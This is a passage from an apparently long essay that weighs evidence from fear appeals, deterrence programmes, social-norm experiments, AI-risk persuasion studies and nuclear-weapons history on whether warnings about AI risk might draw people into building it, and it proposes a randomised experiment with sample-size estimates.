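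van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency*, dispute the harm. They combined 13 studies with 1,536 participants and found no significant overall effect. But they averaged crime together with attitudes and with risk factors such as dropping out of school. They also included programmes in which former prisoners visit schools, and some studies without random assignment. The programmes did improve teenagers' attitudes to crime, by about half a standard deviation.

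Scared Straight remains the strongest example of a campaign that backfired, although the size of the harm is uncertain and the trials are old. In the California trial, teenagers who visited the prison scored better than those who did not on all eight measures of attitude, but the police arrested more of them. California responded by ending the evaluation and keeping the programme. In Illinois, the participants, parents and teachers who answered a survey unanimously supported the programme.

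### Who is giving the warning?

Some warnings about cigarettes have worked, including the "truth" campaign, which began in Florida in 1998 and went national in 2000. It presented itself as a fashionable brand. Its advertisements featured young risk-takers who looked as though they might smoke, talking about how tobacco companies marketed cigarettes and hid the damage to health.

*Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* reports that smoking among young people in Florida fell by 31.3% between the start of the campaign and its end in 2001. It fell by another 14.6% over the next three years, although it rose slightly among those aged 15 or under. Teenage smoking was falling across the country at the time, so the campaign cannot explain the whole decline, but the slower fall afterwards suggests that it contributed.

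Tobacco companies ran their own campaign, with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke". *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* studied both this campaign and "truth", using one survey that followed the same young people over time. Those who remembered "truth" were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered the industry's advertisements were more likely to say they intended to smoke soon, but they were no more likely to start, and their beliefs about tobacco were no different.

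Comparing the two campaigns is more useful than looking at either result alone. If young people who dislike smoking simply remember more advertisements against it, both campaigns should have appeared to work, but the industry campaign did not. It is still a weak example of a backfire, because the only evidence of harm is what people said they would do.

The results probably differed because teenagers did not trust a cigarette company that was paying to tell its future customers not to smoke. Some may have decided that the advertisements were insincere, and others may have heard mainly that smoking was a grown-up choice. However, the messages also differed, since the other campaign gave young people facts about an industry that was trying to fool them instead of telling them what to do. To separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message, researchers would have to show the same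 advertisement under different names. The experiments on film labels did something like this, and students were especially drawn to violent films when the warning came from the Surgeon General.

Government warnings don't always fail. From 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration ran a campaign called The Real Cost, with graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, followed 5,185 young people and found that the campaign was associated with lower odds of starting to smoke. *Impact of The Real Cost Campaign on Adolescents' Recall* found that adolescents who remembered the campaign thought worse of smoking and saw it as riskier. The anti-drug advertisements also came from the government and described harm, but they had no measurable benefit.

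First-hand knowledge is not enough to make a warning work either. Teenagers who heard men serving life sentences describe prison did not behave better. The "truth" anti-smoking campaign probably worked mainly because it gave rebellious teenagers somebody to rebel against. A warning about AI could do the same by criticising the companies that build it, but this only works on people who don't admire those companies.

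The benefits of "truth" may also fade. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, which covers young adults from 2002 to 2017, did not find an effect one or two years later. By then smoking had become much less common among young adults, and fewer of them were watching television.

### Telling people that everybody does it

The evaluators of the anti-drug campaign suggested that it might have backfired by making drug use seem common. Hardly any of its advertisements said that most teenagers don't use drugs. Nearly all of them implied that drugs were a serious problem among young people, so a teenager could reasonably conclude that many others were using them. Psychologists call a belief about what other people do a descriptive norm, and a belief about what other people approve of an injunctive norm. A single advertisement can convince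 a teenager both that adults disapprove of marijuana and that many classmates smoke it.

The evaluation supports parts of this theory. Young people who remembered more advertisements thought marijuana was more common. Among those who had never used it, 21% of those who thought at least some of their peers used it regularly had started within a year, compared with 9% of those who thought few or none did. But teenagers who say their friends smoke marijuana are often right, and those friends can also supply it, so the belief itself may have had little to do with the difference.

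The best-known experiment on descriptive norms took place in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing more than a ton of fossilised wood a month. For *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006), Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues put signs at the start of three paths and scattered 20 marked pieces of wood along each. Every two hours they counted the missing pieces, replaced them and changed the sign. Over five weekends, 2,655 people walked past.

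| Message on the sign | Picture | Pieces stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have taken wood | Three visitors taking wood | 7.92% |
| Most past visitors have left the wood | Three visitors admiring wood | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood | One visitor admiring wood | 5.33% |
| Please don't take the wood | One visitor taking wood, crossed out in red | 1.67% |

People stole significantly more when the sign said that many visitors had taken wood than with the other three signs combined, but this usual summary of the experiment overstates the evidence. The fairest test of a descriptive norm compares the first two signs, which both describe what other visitors do, and the difference between them was not significant. The results are also based on only 55 stolen pieces. The analysis treated each piece separately, so a family that took several pieces would have counted several times.

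The 2006 experiment also didn't show that the worst sign backfired. Every path had a sign, so the worst one may have reduced theft, but by less than the others did. According to a Macmillan textbook caption, *Sign used in a field experiment in Petrified Forest National Park*, visitors took more wood with the sign than without one, but Cialdini and colleagues report no such comparison in their paper.

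The sign with the plainest prohibition worked best. This counts against the idea that forbidding something makes it attractive, although the sign said "please" and few visitors would have thought they had a right to the wood.

A study of household energy use provides stronger evidence. In 2007, Wesley Schultz and colleagues told people how much energy others in their area were using. In a 2018 retrospective on the experiment, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues report that households that had been using little energy began to use more. The harm is clear, at least for those households, and the people who responded were adults. But the message gave them a figure to compare themselves with, and a warning that only suggests something is common may have less effect.

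Cialdini and colleagues list three other programmes that went wrong. In one, young women at a university described their own eating disorders, and those who took part in the programme ended up with more symptoms. In another, New Jersey teenagers learned how many people their age killed themselves, and became more likely to see suicide as a possible solution to their problems. In the third, younger pupils practised resisting classmates who pressed them to drink, and came to believe drinking was more common than they had thought. This last programme was the only one in which researchers measured how common participants thought the behaviour was. The talks about eating disorders might have done harm in another way, such as by teaching the audience new methods of losing weight.

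### Curiosity, bad company and exaggeration

Curiosity is a natural explanation for why the anti-drug campaign backfired. A teenager who had never thought about marijuana would have heard about it two or three times a week for years. But the evaluators did not ask whether the advertisements had made anyone curious, so there is no direct evidence. Teenagers who remembered more advertisements were a little less likely to say they would definitely not try marijuana, which could reflect curiosity or a belief that everyone else was trying it. If describing a danger generally made teenagers curious enough to try it, The Real Cost should have led more of them to smoke.

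Scared Straight may have done harm by bringing delinquent boys together. Some trials took them around in groups of 15 or 20, and boys who met on the tour could have become friends and committed crimes together. *Juvenile delinquency, welfare, justice and therapeutic interventions* attributes young people's worse behavior after going through the courts partly to contact with other delinquents, and partly to being treated as criminals and coming to see themselves that way.

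A few details of the prison trials fit this explanation. The 1967 Michigan programme had one of the worst results, though as far as is known it involved only tours in groups of 15, with no frightening talk. In Texas, 39% of the boys who had counselling but never went to the prison offended, compared with 36% of those who only went to the prison. That could be chance, but it suggests that the horrors of prison may not have been the problem. But a calmer programme in Mississippi, also run in groups, showed little difference. None of the researchers checked whether the boys stayed in touch, and Petrosino and colleagues note that the trials did not measure anything that could settle why the visits did harm. A direct test would send some boys to the prison in groups and others alone.

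A campaign can also lose its credibility by exaggerating. The New Jersey prisoners exaggerated, but the Michigan tours seem to have involved no stories at all and did about as badly. Britain's advertisements against heroin in the 1980s are a better example, because a market research company asked 700 young people about their beliefs before and after the campaign, as *Just say know* recounts. Afterwards, more of them held the false belief that heroin inevitably killed its users. They also said they would be less likely to take heroin if a friend offered it.

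The exaggeration may have helped in the short run. It could have done harm later, if people who had believed the advertisements met a healthy heroin user and stopped trusting official advice on drugs. This is plausible, but the survey did not follow people long enough to test it. Of the four explanations, only the one about descriptive norms has direct experimental support, and the best evidence for it comes from household energy use.

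### From teenagers to engineers

Most people who might build AI are older than the boys in the prison trials and very different from them. An engineer considering a job at an AI company can talk to its employees, while a 13-year-old may know little about marijuana beyond what is on television. So the results for drug advertisements probably apply best to students who have only just heard of AI.

The evidence on descriptive norms applies more widely, since it includes adults. It is relevant to AI even though hardly anybody builds it and no warning could persuade people that most of their neighbours do. Fewer than 5% of visitors steal petrified wood, yet the sign backfired because it made theft seem normal. People also compare themselves mainly with others like them. An engineer who reads a warning that every major company is racing to build superintelligence is also being told that talented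 engineers are joining the race. Cialdini's advice would be to say that most people in the field are doing something else, where this is true. It often is, since most respondents to the American AI association's survey did not put the pursuit of AGI first.

Still, rarity can attract people to a profession in a way that it doesn't attract them to theft, since nobody becomes famous for taking a piece of fossilised wood. If a warning says that a few hundred people are deciding the future of humanity, an ambitious reader may want to be one of them, so stressing how small the group is could make things worse. None of the campaigns tested anything like this.

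The marijuana advertisements also warned of a different kind of harm, to teenagers' own brains and schoolwork, so a teenager who believed them had a selfish reason to stay away. An engineer who refuses to build AI gains almost no such protection. The theft of petrified wood is a better comparison, because each theft damages something that belongs to everybody, and one honest visitor cannot save the forest. The worst sign might also have failed because visitors who read that other people were carrying the forest away decided to take a piece while there was still some left. Many builders argue similarly when they say that somebody will create superintelligence whatever they do.

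Bringing people together may matter more for AI than it did for crime. Evidence of this effect from the prison trials is thin, but DeepMind's founders reached their first major investor through the Singularity Summit. A meeting about the dangers of AI could also introduce a founder to investors and colleagues, even if nobody there makes building AI sound more attractive.

The campaigns also show that people are bad at judging how a warning will affect them. After the experiment in the Petrified Forest, the park's managers decided to keep telling visitors how much wood others had stolen, because visitors had told rangers in interviews that this information would make them less likely to steal. Engineers who say that a warning put them off building AI, or that it made no difference, could be just as wrong.

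## What do frightening messages do, and what have tests with AI warnings found?

Scared Straight and the harsher marijuana advertisements were fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. Many warnings about AI are fear appeals too. Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly messages about topics like smoking, driving and disease. They have also begun to test warnings about AI, but so far have mainly measured what people believe.

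### How people respond to a threat

The best-known account of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* explains that a person who meets a frightening message first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems minor or remote, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. For example, a smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer but doubt that they can quit.

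People who feel threatened usually act against the danger if they believe they can do something about it. If they feel helpless, they try to get rid of the fear instead. They may avoid the subject, decide that the message is exaggerated, or get angry with whoever sent it. For example, a driver who has seen a frightening film about texting while driving might conclude that they can do it safely even if others can't.

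In 2000, Witte and Allen combined the existing experiments and found roughly what the model predicts. Strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when the message also gave people confidence that they could act, and produced the most defensive reactions when it didn't.

### What 248 samples showed

Fifteen years later, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) reviewed a larger set of experiments, combining 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. In each experiment, one group saw a frightening message and the other saw a milder message or none. On average, the frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, so a typical person who saw it was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect is modest but well established, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.35.

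The reviewers then looked for conditions that made fear appeals work better or worse.

| Type of message | Average effect | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the advice works or that people can follow it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Does not say so | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| Concerns the environment or society | 0.24 | 13 |
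| Mentions death, and asks people to give up something that supports their self-esteem | −0.11 | 18 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that they had found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. The only negative average in the table could easily be due to chance, but it is in the row that most resembles a warning about extinction addressed to an AI engineer. That row covers messages such as those telling people who pride themselves on their driving to drive differently, and many engineers are proud of building AI. The true effect of these messages could plausibly be anywhere from −0.41 to 0.18, so the review does not rule out a moderate backfire among AI engineers.

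Fear appeals also worked better on women than on men. The effect rose by about 0.03 for every ten percentage points of women in the sample, which implies a gap of about 0.3 between all-female and all-male audiences. That gap is as large as the average effect of a fear appeal. Most people who study AI are men, so warnings may deter them less than the average suggests. Making a warning more frightening probably wouldn't help, because very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison.

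A 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer, included in the review, suggests that a warning can have a very large effect on people who know nothing else about its subject. Frightening messages about marijuana hardly changed anyone's intention to use it, but one about a fictional drug had an effect of 1.66, nearly six times the average for fear appeals. In the experiments on film labels, warnings about invented films made students want to see them more. When people know little about something, a warning may therefore deter or attract them more strongly, and which it does may depend on whether the thing seems likely to hurt the person who tries it.

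Results also varied between samples far more than chance would explain, and many were negative, so some messages may well have backfired even though no type of message did so reliably. Researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message in about four-fifths of the samples.

### The case that fear needs efficacy

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had already argued that most of these experiments were too poorly designed to test the theory. They kept only studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did rather than what they thought or intended. In the six studies that qualified, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31. When efficacy was low, raising the threat seemed to make behaviour worse, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. *Fear Appeals*,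 a textbook chapter, accordingly advises using fear only if the audience already believes it can act or the message gives it strong reasons to think so.

The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Messages that don't mention efficacy can still reach people who already feel able to protect themselves. Someone who has never taken a drug, for example, doesn't need to be told how to avoid it. So the positive effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for messages without efficacy statements doesn't show that fear works on people who feel helpless. But six studies are very few, and the harm that Peters and colleagues suspected may not be real. Frightening messages probably do a little good in most cases, and are probably riskiest when people can see nothing useful to do.

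### What can an engineer do about extinction?

Most people who hear that AI might kill everyone can't do much about it. They can sign a petition or write to a politician, but few will expect this to stop a company with billions of dollars. Witte's model predicts that many of them will stop thinking about the subject. That would disappoint the people giving the warnings, but it wouldn't lead anyone to build AI.

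A skilled engineer has more choices. The obvious one is to refuse to build AI, which is easy, but the engineer may think it useless because somebody else will take the job. Joining a company that promises to build AI carefully seems better, because the engineer has the skills to get hired and can believe that the work will make a catastrophe less likely. It also pays well. If a warning makes the threat vivid but doesn't recommend any action, an engineer looking for something to do may well choose such a job.

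Safety work could satisfy the same need, but many researchers don't know how to start. Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers in early 2022, and 55 of them answered a question about whether they would work on the alignment problem. Thirteen were potentially interested, but almost all of them said they would first need to learn more or have a more specific research question or some incentive. Someone who already knows how to train large models can join a company that trains them without any of these.

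In Witte's terms, the engineer who joins a careful company may be acting to reduce the danger, as a good fear appeal is meant to make people do, or may be trying to get rid of fear. Deciding that one's own company will build superintelligence safely is much like deciding that one can text safely. The job application doesn't show which motive is stronger, but the engineer's response to evidence that the company is making things worse could. Someone who mainly wants to reduce the danger should be interested in that evidence and willing to leave because of it, while someone who mainly wants to feel better will avoid it.

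This applies the model to a case nobody has tested. People in the fear-appeal experiments were nearly always told what to do, and almost all of them could protect themselves by doing it.

### Do warnings about AI change what people believe?

A few headlines can make AI seem more dangerous, as Hoes and Gilardi found in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

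In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The rise was similar in the third experiment, at 0.25 points. That experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was only 0.31 points and could have been chance after correcting for the number of tests. People in every group remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. These experiments are the best evidence that risk warnings change beliefs, because they were large and had control groups, but each person took part only once, so they can't show whether the change lasted.

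A longer text can have an effect that lasts at least a month. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, published on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander asked more than 3,000 readers to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their date of birth. Four were about AI risk, including a draft of his *Superintelligence FAQ*, and the fifth was a placebo about whether we live in a simulation. Concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. All four AI essays did better than the placebo and about equally well, and roughly two-thirds of the effect remained after a month.

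A commenter on the blog objected that participants could easily tell whether their essay was meant to persuade them, and may have reported more concern out of politeness to a writer they liked. Alexander replied that some participants had not understood what their essay had to do with AI risk. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since most presumably did understand. Another commenter pointed out that 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 took the second. If those who found the topic tiresome were more likely to drop out, the effect after a month would look larger than it was.

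The blog's readers were also unusually familiar with the debate about AI risk. Only about 2% had never heard of it, and 60% knew it fairly well. Readers who knew it only a little became just 0.8 points more concerned, which was not clearly more than everyone else, though people who already know an argument might be expected to be harder to persuade.

Short arguments shown to ordinary Americans had less effect. In AI Impacts' test, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

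One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Many people seem willing to call almost anything that sounds like an argument compelling.

Warnings also did badly when they came with counterarguments. In an earlier round with 40 people, where every argument was presented that way, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. The least effective argument in the main round was that experts are worried. A reader suggested that this was because it gave 5% as an example of an expert's estimate. Half the participants had started above 11%, so the example may have reassured some of them.

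### How the question affects the answer

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, each read one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophe. But nobody read a neutral text for comparison, and Wilson measured the change only by asking people whether they had changed. Anyone who has just read about a danger can guess which answer is expected. When AI Impacts asked people for an estimate before and after reading, only a fifth raised theirs. The texts were different, but the difference in questions probably explains much of the gap between 79% and 20%.

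In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded as the Singularity Institute. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the arguments and objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

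That rise is smaller than it sounds, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. There was no control group. The survey also asked people to assume that nobody would get in the way of the companies building AI, which probably raised the estimates both before and after the talk.

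The event is poor evidence of how a warning affects people who didn't seek one out. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death, and they arrived with an estimate of the risk ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Only 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both questionnaires. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and nobody surveyed the audience again later.

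Still, of the 15 people in the audience who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. If newcomers are easier to persuade, a warning should affect students more than people already working in AI. But only 13 of the 89 were students, and the blog experiment showed little sign of the same pattern.

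### Do AI researchers respond?

Field tested this in his survey of AI experts by randomly giving each expert one of four texts to read. Three were warnings, including a passage from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction. The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

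Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only an effect about three times as large as that of the average fear appeal. Asking each person the same questions before and after makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but it could easily have missed an ordinary effect. Some of the experts' comments are more informative. One expert, when asked what was wrong with the reading, complained that America was restricting AI when "the enemy nations" were already overtaking it. A rival might respond to a warning this way, but this is a single comment, and the respondent may have thought this for years.

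Gates's interviews were much longer than any of these texts, at 40 to 60 minutes each, and seem to have had a greater effect. Gates contacted 86 of the 97 researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. Among those followed up, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

These answers have the same weakness as Wilson's, because people were reporting their own sense of having changed to someone they had spent an hour with. There was also no comparison group, and many other things could have changed an AI researcher's mind in 2022, including the new programs that produced pictures from written descriptions. But the follow-up came after several months and nearly everyone replied, both of which are rare in this field.

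None of the researchers who did something new at work had told Gates in the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. What people say about their future work may therefore poorly predict what they do. Gates asked only whether the interview had led to new actions, so a yes could have come from an engineer who started testing models for dangerous behaviour or from one who decided that AGI was close and started working on it.

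### Danger and power

The tests also contain hints that warnings make AI seem more powerful. In the Slate Star Codex experiment, two of the participants' average ratings rose slightly. Their rating of how likely people are to invent human-level AI before 2100 went from 5.7 to 5.9 out of ten, and their rating of how likely that AI is to become superintelligent within a year of its invention went from 4.8 to 5.2.

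In Gates's interviews, 30 of the researchers said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of those 30 also estimated when it might happen. Gates and a colleague checked four of these nine transcripts, and in all four the estimate came after the denial. Perhaps the discussion of risk persuaded these researchers that AGI was possible, or perhaps they were only being cooperative when pressed for a date. A researcher who thinks AGI is impossible has no reason to try to build it, so if they did change their minds, they lost one reason to ignore it.

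Hoes and Gilardi could probably say more about this than anyone else. In their second experiment, with 3,000 people, they measured how powerful participants thought AI was and how they felt about it. Their article concentrates on other outcomes, but they have published the data, so anyone could easily check whether headlines about catastrophe made AI seem more powerful than headlines about its benefits did.

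Seeing AI as powerful is very different from wanting to build it. A person can finish an article about nuclear weapons more impressed by their power but with no wish to design one.

### From belief to action

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, studied which AI warnings would lead Americans to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed them, four at a time, to 1,063 people, who picked the most and least compelling of each four. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst.

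This method can only rank messages against each other, so the extinction messages could have moved many people and still come last. They also did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, the group most likely to be choosing a career, where extinction ranked fourth of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute their result partly to people avoiding reminders of death. The fear-appeal experiments give this explanation little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions about death drawn from the same theory and found support for none of them. A simpler explanation is that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than to imagine the end of humanity.

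A footnote to the study is more relevant to builders than the ranking. It says of the AI safety community, "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and suggests that such people are unusual. If they are, the average American's reaction to an extinction message is weak evidence about the few people who go into AI work of any kind because of it.

Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the famous 2023 statement, according to the same study. This is mild evidence that the statement didn't make huge numbers of people curious. But a student who became interested in AI because of it would probably have searched for a machine learning course rather than for "AI extinction".

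The closest thing to a test of career interest is an Australian school study by Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*. They surveyed pupils aged 12 to 17 before and after a day of workshops on how AI works and the ethics of using it. Depending on the timetable, pupils then learned about either safety and misinformation or AI in careers and industries. Interest in an AI career rose by a small but statistically significant amount. A randomly chosen pupil from the later survey would be more interested than one from the earlier survey about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

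These results do not show that learning about the dangers of AI attracted the pupils to it. The safety lessons covered deepfakes and personal data, not the possibility that AI might destroy humanity. Some pupils had a lesson about careers instead, which could have raised their interest by itself. The study had no control group, and the surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not compare a pupil's two answers. They analysed 205 answers from before the workshops and only 163 from afterwards. If bored pupils were less likely to hand in the second survey, interest would seem to rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

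No published experiment appears to have given people a warning about catastrophic AI and then measured whether they wanted to work on building it. Existing tests have instead measured belief, and sometimes concern or support for regulation. They show that warnings can make people somewhat more worried, which is consistent both with warnings deterring builders and with warnings recruiting careful ones.

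### The missing experiment

A direct test would be simple. Researchers could take several thousand students who are about to graduate in computer science, mathematics or physics, and randomly send each student one of three texts. These would be a risk warning, an equally vivid description of the good that advanced AI might do, and a neutral text about a technical subject, such as how factories make computer chips. Over the next two years, the researchers would record who applied for capabilities work, who applied for safety work, and who did neither.

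Comparing the warning with the optimistic text would help explain any effect. If both raised applications for capabilities work by the same amount, the likely reason would be that both made AI seem important. If only the warning raised them, students would more likely have been drawn by the danger or by the wish to prevent it. Counting applications for the two kinds of work separately matters because a warning could move students from one to the other without changing the total number of applications.

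The main difficulty is the number of students. Suppose that 5% of those who read the neutral text apply for capabilities work, and that the warning raises this to 6%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.05)² ≈ 8,200.

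The 7.85 comes from the two conventions about error, and the expression in the first brackets measures how much the results would vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

| Applications rise from 5% to | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 7% | 2,200 |
| 6% | 8,200 |
| 5.5% | 31,200 |

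Three groups of 8,200 would total about 24,600 students, almost as many people as in all the fear-appeal experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis. Comparing three pairs of groups would call for a stricter standard, which would raise the number in each group to about 10,900. Friends might also show each other the texts, so it would be safer to give everyone in a class the same one. But classmates tend to make similar choices, so each additional student in a class adds less information. With classes of 30 and a correlation of only 0.02 between classmates, each group would need about 12,900 students instead of 8,200.

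These numbers are large but plausible. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people, and universities already email their students about jobs. The blog experiment lost a third of its participants at the follow-up survey. Researchers could avoid this by asking for permission to look up participants' later jobs on public professional profiles, though they would see only who got a job, not who applied.

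A useful variation, based on Witte's model, would give every student the same warning but vary the last paragraph, which would mention a company that promises to build AI carefully, mention openings in safety research, or suggest no action. If hearing about the careful company leads frightened engineers to build AI, the first version should produce the most applications for capabilities work. If people find such companies on their own, the version with no advice should produce nearly as many.

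An experiment that confirmed the worry would have recruited people to build dangerous AI, which is an ethical objection to running it. A rise from 5% to 6% among 8,200 students means about 82 extra applicants, and many of those hired would have filled jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else. This seems a small harm compared with continuing to send untested warnings to millions of people.

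A more serious problem is that students have already heard many warnings about AI. The experiment would measure the effect of one more, which is probably smaller than the effect of the first. It could not show how *Superintelligence* affected someone who read it in 2014.

It would also be nearly useless for detecting very rare effects, such as a warning leading someone to found a company. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who hear a warning would have become a builder anyway, and that the warning recruits one more in 100,000. Detecting that increase would take about 160 million people in each group.

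## Have warnings drawn scientists into other dangerous technologies?

History can sometimes reveal effects too rare for an experiment to detect, because weapons programmes leave records of who started them and why. Scientists have warned about nuclear weapons, germ warfare, genetic engineering and, most recently, a kind of artificial bacterium. After hearing these warnings, some people started building the technology they had been warned about, while others stopped working on it.

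### Szilard's alarm

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared it from the start. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) how Szilard tried to keep it under control. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found the idea of secrecy alien.

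In January 1939, news reached New York that scientists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

By early April, Szilard and his friends had almost succeeded. Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay publication, a group in Washington had promised to cooperate, and two prominent British physicists supported the plan, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. The French were alarmed by Hitler too, but they doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and they expected trouble raising money for nuclear power if somebody else published first. They had also read a news release that wrongly suggested an American group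 had already beaten them to their main result.

The French published their next paper on 22 April 1939, and it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and meanwhile begin his own experiments. Three German scientists wrote to their government. Official research began in both countries. A warning that uranium might make a terrible bomb also gave a government a reason to pay for more physics.

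Szilard's alarm became a reason to build the bomb once he could no longer hope to keep the discovery from Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write. People often credit this letter with starting the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, but its immediate result was a government committee that, by Weart's account, did almost nothing. In April 1940 Szilard asked the committee to do something about secrecy, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

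A calculation persuaded governments to do more. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed. They too feared that Germany would get one first. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that six British physicists checked the argument and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was possible, probably within two or three years, and that Churchill then decided to build one. He adds that the British shared the report with American scientists, and that in October Roosevelt told his adviser Vannevar Bush to explore the idea.

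Fear of Germany motivated the refugees, but it had little effect on the American government until somebody showed that a bomb was feasible. Many warnings about AI risk contain both messages, that the technology is dangerous and that it is feasible. A warning that superintelligence would be dangerous is like Einstein's letter, while a warning that companies will probably have it in three years is more like the British report.

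The German project turned out to be weak. Holloway has seen an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on it in total. In 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer thought the physicists weren't serious. Szilard could not have foreseen this in 1939. Some Germans were also worried about America. Heisenberg later attributed the Nazi government's new interest in nuclear physics to concern about an American bomb, according to *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, a Literary Hub extract from a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy.

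### What Flerov noticed

Szilard eventually got the secrecy he wanted. In June 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, he and his colleagues had stopped sensitive results from appearing, without help from the government. Fermi had already agreed to withhold an important measurement. German scientists later got the same quantity wrong and gave up on a promising kind of reactor. Weart thinks the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published.

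But a sudden stop in publication can also alert other countries to secret research. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, wanted his country to restart the nuclear research it had suspended after the German invasion, but neither his colleagues nor government officials would listen. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Peierls tells the story in a 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books.

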